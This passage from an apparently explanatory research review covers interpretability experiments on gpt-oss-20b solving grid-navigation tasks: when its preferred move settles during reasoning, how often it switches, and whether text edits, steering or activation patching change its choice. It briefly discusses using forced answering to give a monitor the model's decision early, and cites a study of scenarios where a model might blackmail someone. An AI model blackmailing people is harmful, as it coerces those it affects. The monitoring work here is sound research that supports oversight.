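The drop in location accuracy also doesn't show that the model lost access to its location, because the grid is still in the prompt and attention can retrieve it. Arghal and colleagues found a similar drop, from 75% to 60%, in how well probes could reconstruct the whole grid. At every grid size, the agent's moves fitted the true grid better than the decoded one. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of moves were optimal on the true grid and 90.1% on the decoded grid, so the agent must have used information that the probes missed.

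### Six switches before a typical move

The middle-layer probes in this study read the agent's beliefs about the state, not its preferred move. To track the preferred move, Okcu and colleagues used forced answering, which runs the full network. They interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, usually 20 tokens apart, and compared the probabilities of the four moves. The results therefore show when a preference changes during the reasoning, but not at which layer.

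Across 1,276 decisions, the average probability of the agent's eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed an average of 6.0 times before the commitment point, which came a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. At the last point tested, the forced move matched the actual move in every decision.

This was mostly gradual. The chance of a switch by the next test point fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last. On maths and exam questions, by contrast, Scalena and colleagues found that the same model usually reached its answer in one sharp step.

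Six switches may not mean six considered changes of mind, because when the four probabilities are close together, as they often are early on, a small fluctuation makes a different move the most probable. Counting only switches where the new favourite leads by a clear margin would give a better estimate of how often the agent changes its mind. Even when a move had a probability above 0.9, the preferred move switched at least once more in 8.9% of cases.

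Some early commitment also reflects a default toward "right". Before any reasoning, the model gave "right" an average probability of 0.66 in decisions where it eventually went right. "Up" and "down" started at 0.14 in the decisions that ended with them. Decisions to go right settled at a median of 39% of the way through the reasoning, and decisions to go down at 61%. When a decision settled early, the reasoning may have confirmed a default that suited the position.

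### Before the announcement, but often after the first mention

Whether the model's preference settles before the text reveals it depends on which part of the text we compare it with. The model usually named at least one possible move before its preference settled. Its reasoning first mentioned a candidate move at a median of 30% of the way through, and the preference had settled by then in only 37.0% of decisions.

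By contrast, the preference almost always settled before explicit commitment. Okcu and colleagues define this commitment as the first concluding sentence that names the eventual move, provided that no later sentence names another. They found such a sentence in 753 decisions, and in 99.87% of these the preference had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

Someone reading along would often see candidate moves before the model had settled on one, but would have to wait a long time for the model to state its choice. Forced answering could give a monitor the result earlier. The 99.87% is less striking because the definition places explicit commitment late, and a model about to write its conclusion would normally give the same answer if interrupted just before it.

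The researchers also analyzed just the points before any move had appeared in the text. The probability of the eventual move still rose from 0.35 to 0.92, so the model wasn't just repeating a move it had written. But the late points in this subset come only from decisions in which the model reasoned for a long time without naming a move, and those decisions may not be typical.

### What changes when the preference changes

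Okcu and colleagues tested whether correcting a mistake about the grid could cause the model to switch moves. They interrupted the reasoning in 46 decisions and asked six questions: whether there was a wall on each of the four sides, whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open. An answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse in only 14 of 682 switches (2.1%). In 66 of the 161 switches from an optimal move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

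Corrected beliefs about these six facts therefore explain few switches. But the questions did not cover the route. An agent can have correct beliefs about where every wall is and still change its move after recalculating the lengths of two paths.

The answers about the grid helped predict when a preferred move that was optimal would stop being so within three sentences. A predictor that used progress through the reasoning and the current move probabilities reached 0.273 on a precision–recall score where random ranking gets 0.066. Adding the answers raised this to 0.334.

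A further analysis comes closest to detecting revisions from a middle layer. The researchers averaged the layer-15 activations over each sentence of reasoning and sorted the sentences into 12 clusters without using any labels. Four clusters were 1.33 to 1.65 times as common at switches as elsewhere in the same decision. They were more common whether the switch improved the move or made it worse, so they seem to mark revision in general rather than the correction of errors. They would be nearly useless for detecting individual switches, because only about 4.6% of all sentences contain a switch, and the share would be only about 8% even in the cluster most strongly associated with them.

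### Rewriting the text and editing the activations

Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the preferred move. In one experiment, they took 396 pairs of decisions that had ended in different moves, combined the prompt from one with the beginning of the reasoning from the other, and forced an immediate answer. The move from the decision that supplied the reasoning received an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much reasoning they transplanted, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move from the decision that supplied the prompt.

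The result for the shortest transplants, which contain about 10% of the reasoning, is hard to interpret. In ordinary runs, the eventual move had an average probability of only 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning. The selected pairs must differ from typical decisions, and a default such as "right" may account for part of the effect.

In another experiment, they added one sentence claiming that the model's second choice was the correct move. The activation edits changed the states of up to the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far. The table shows how often each intervention made the intended move the model's top choice.

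| Intervention | Intended move on top |
|---|---|
| Transplanting about 90% of another decision's reasoning | 68.9% |
| Adding a sentence, eventual move's probability below 0.7 | 100% |
| Adding a sentence, eventual move's probability 0.95 or more | 62.5% |
| Steering towards a move | 3.6% |
| Steering in a random direction | 3.6% |
| Replacing a few dimensions of the 12-token state | 0% |
| Replacing the whole 12-token state, best layer | 20.8% |

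A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the added sentence mattered. But the researchers forced the model to answer immediately after each change. The maths experiments in the previous section showed that a model that follows an inserted error when interrupted may recover from it if allowed to continue.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did let the model continue after they inserted a sentence, in scenarios where it might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other runs had effects close to zero on average. Sentences that the model itself had produced at the same point, and that the researchers selected for their meaning, had much larger effects. The grid experiments may therefore overstate how much a sentence written by hand or taken from another run would change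 the agent's final move.

In some agents, the reasoning text strongly influences the action. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a driving model that reasons in writing before it acts. When they replaced its reasoning with an incorrect version and left the camera images unchanged, its F1 score for navigation decisions fell from 72.14% to 11.84%.

### Were the edits too weak, or is the information unused?

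Okcu and colleagues chose the 12-token site because a readout there could predict how concentrated the model's preference was. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, compared with 0.64 for a baseline based on the length of the reasoning. But concentration doesn't identify which move the model favours, and a site that is good for reading concentration can still be a poor place to change the favoured move. The failed edits therefore don't show that the model doesn't use a decodable preference for a move.

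The comparison with text is also uneven. Transplanted reasoning can run to hundreds of tokens, and it changes the model's states at every layer. The activation edits left the prompt and most of the reasoning intact, so attention could bring the original information back. Arghal and colleagues saw that this matters in their own patching experiment, which copied states between two grids with different best moves. Patching layer 7, 15 or 23 alone never changed the move in 456 attempts, while patching all layers together always did. That success is unsurprising, because patching every layer of the grid's tokens is much like showing the model the other grid, but the contrast suggests that none of the three layers controls the choice alone.

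Replacing the full 12-token state with a copied one changed the move in 25.0% of pairs. In 20.8% of pairs, the new move was the one that belonged to the copied state. That is five sixths of the changes, whereas random disruption would produce that move about a third of the time. The model therefore seems to use some of the information in these states.

Failed steering is weak evidence in other settings too. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) found that, on a syntax task, steering along a probe-derived direction had no effect at any strength, but patching whole states at certain layers changed the model's behaviour. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) found that, on geometry problems, restoring the original states often restored a probe's prediction, but steering along an average difference did not reliably control the output.

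Edits that were too narrow, or aimed at the wrong feature, thus explain the result better than the model not using the information. The researchers could not check the steering method itself because they had no direction already known to work in gpt-oss-20b. A direction fitted to the preferred move, at a layer chosen by patching, would be a fairer test. That approach gave complete control over tool calls in Qwen3-8B on short prompts.

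### From a 9×9 grid to larger agents

The grid allows measurements that would be very difficult elsewhere. Because the best moves are known, Okcu and colleagues could count the switches that made a decision worse. And since there are only four possible moves, one forced answer gives the probability of each. A coding agent can write any command, so a researcher would first have to group its possible actions, for instance into "edit the file", "run the tests" and "ask the user".

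The commitment figures come from one model on one layout. The default towards "right" may be specific to that layout, and the median commitment point of 0.49 shouldn't be applied to other tasks. Even on this grid, the median ranged from 0.32 for the shortest quarter of reasoning texts to 0.60 for the longest.

Larger agents also have to remember what they have done and act on incomplete information, and the main grid task requires neither. Arghal and colleagues tried a version in which the agent could see only nearby cells and received a history of its moves. gpt-oss-20b walked into walls, retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends, and it almost never considered its past actions in its reasoning. The researchers left this version out of the main study because they could not tell whether the agent lacked ability or was failing to pursue the goal. Unlike the main task, this version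 would give an agent reason to revise its plan between steps, after seeing a new part of the grid.
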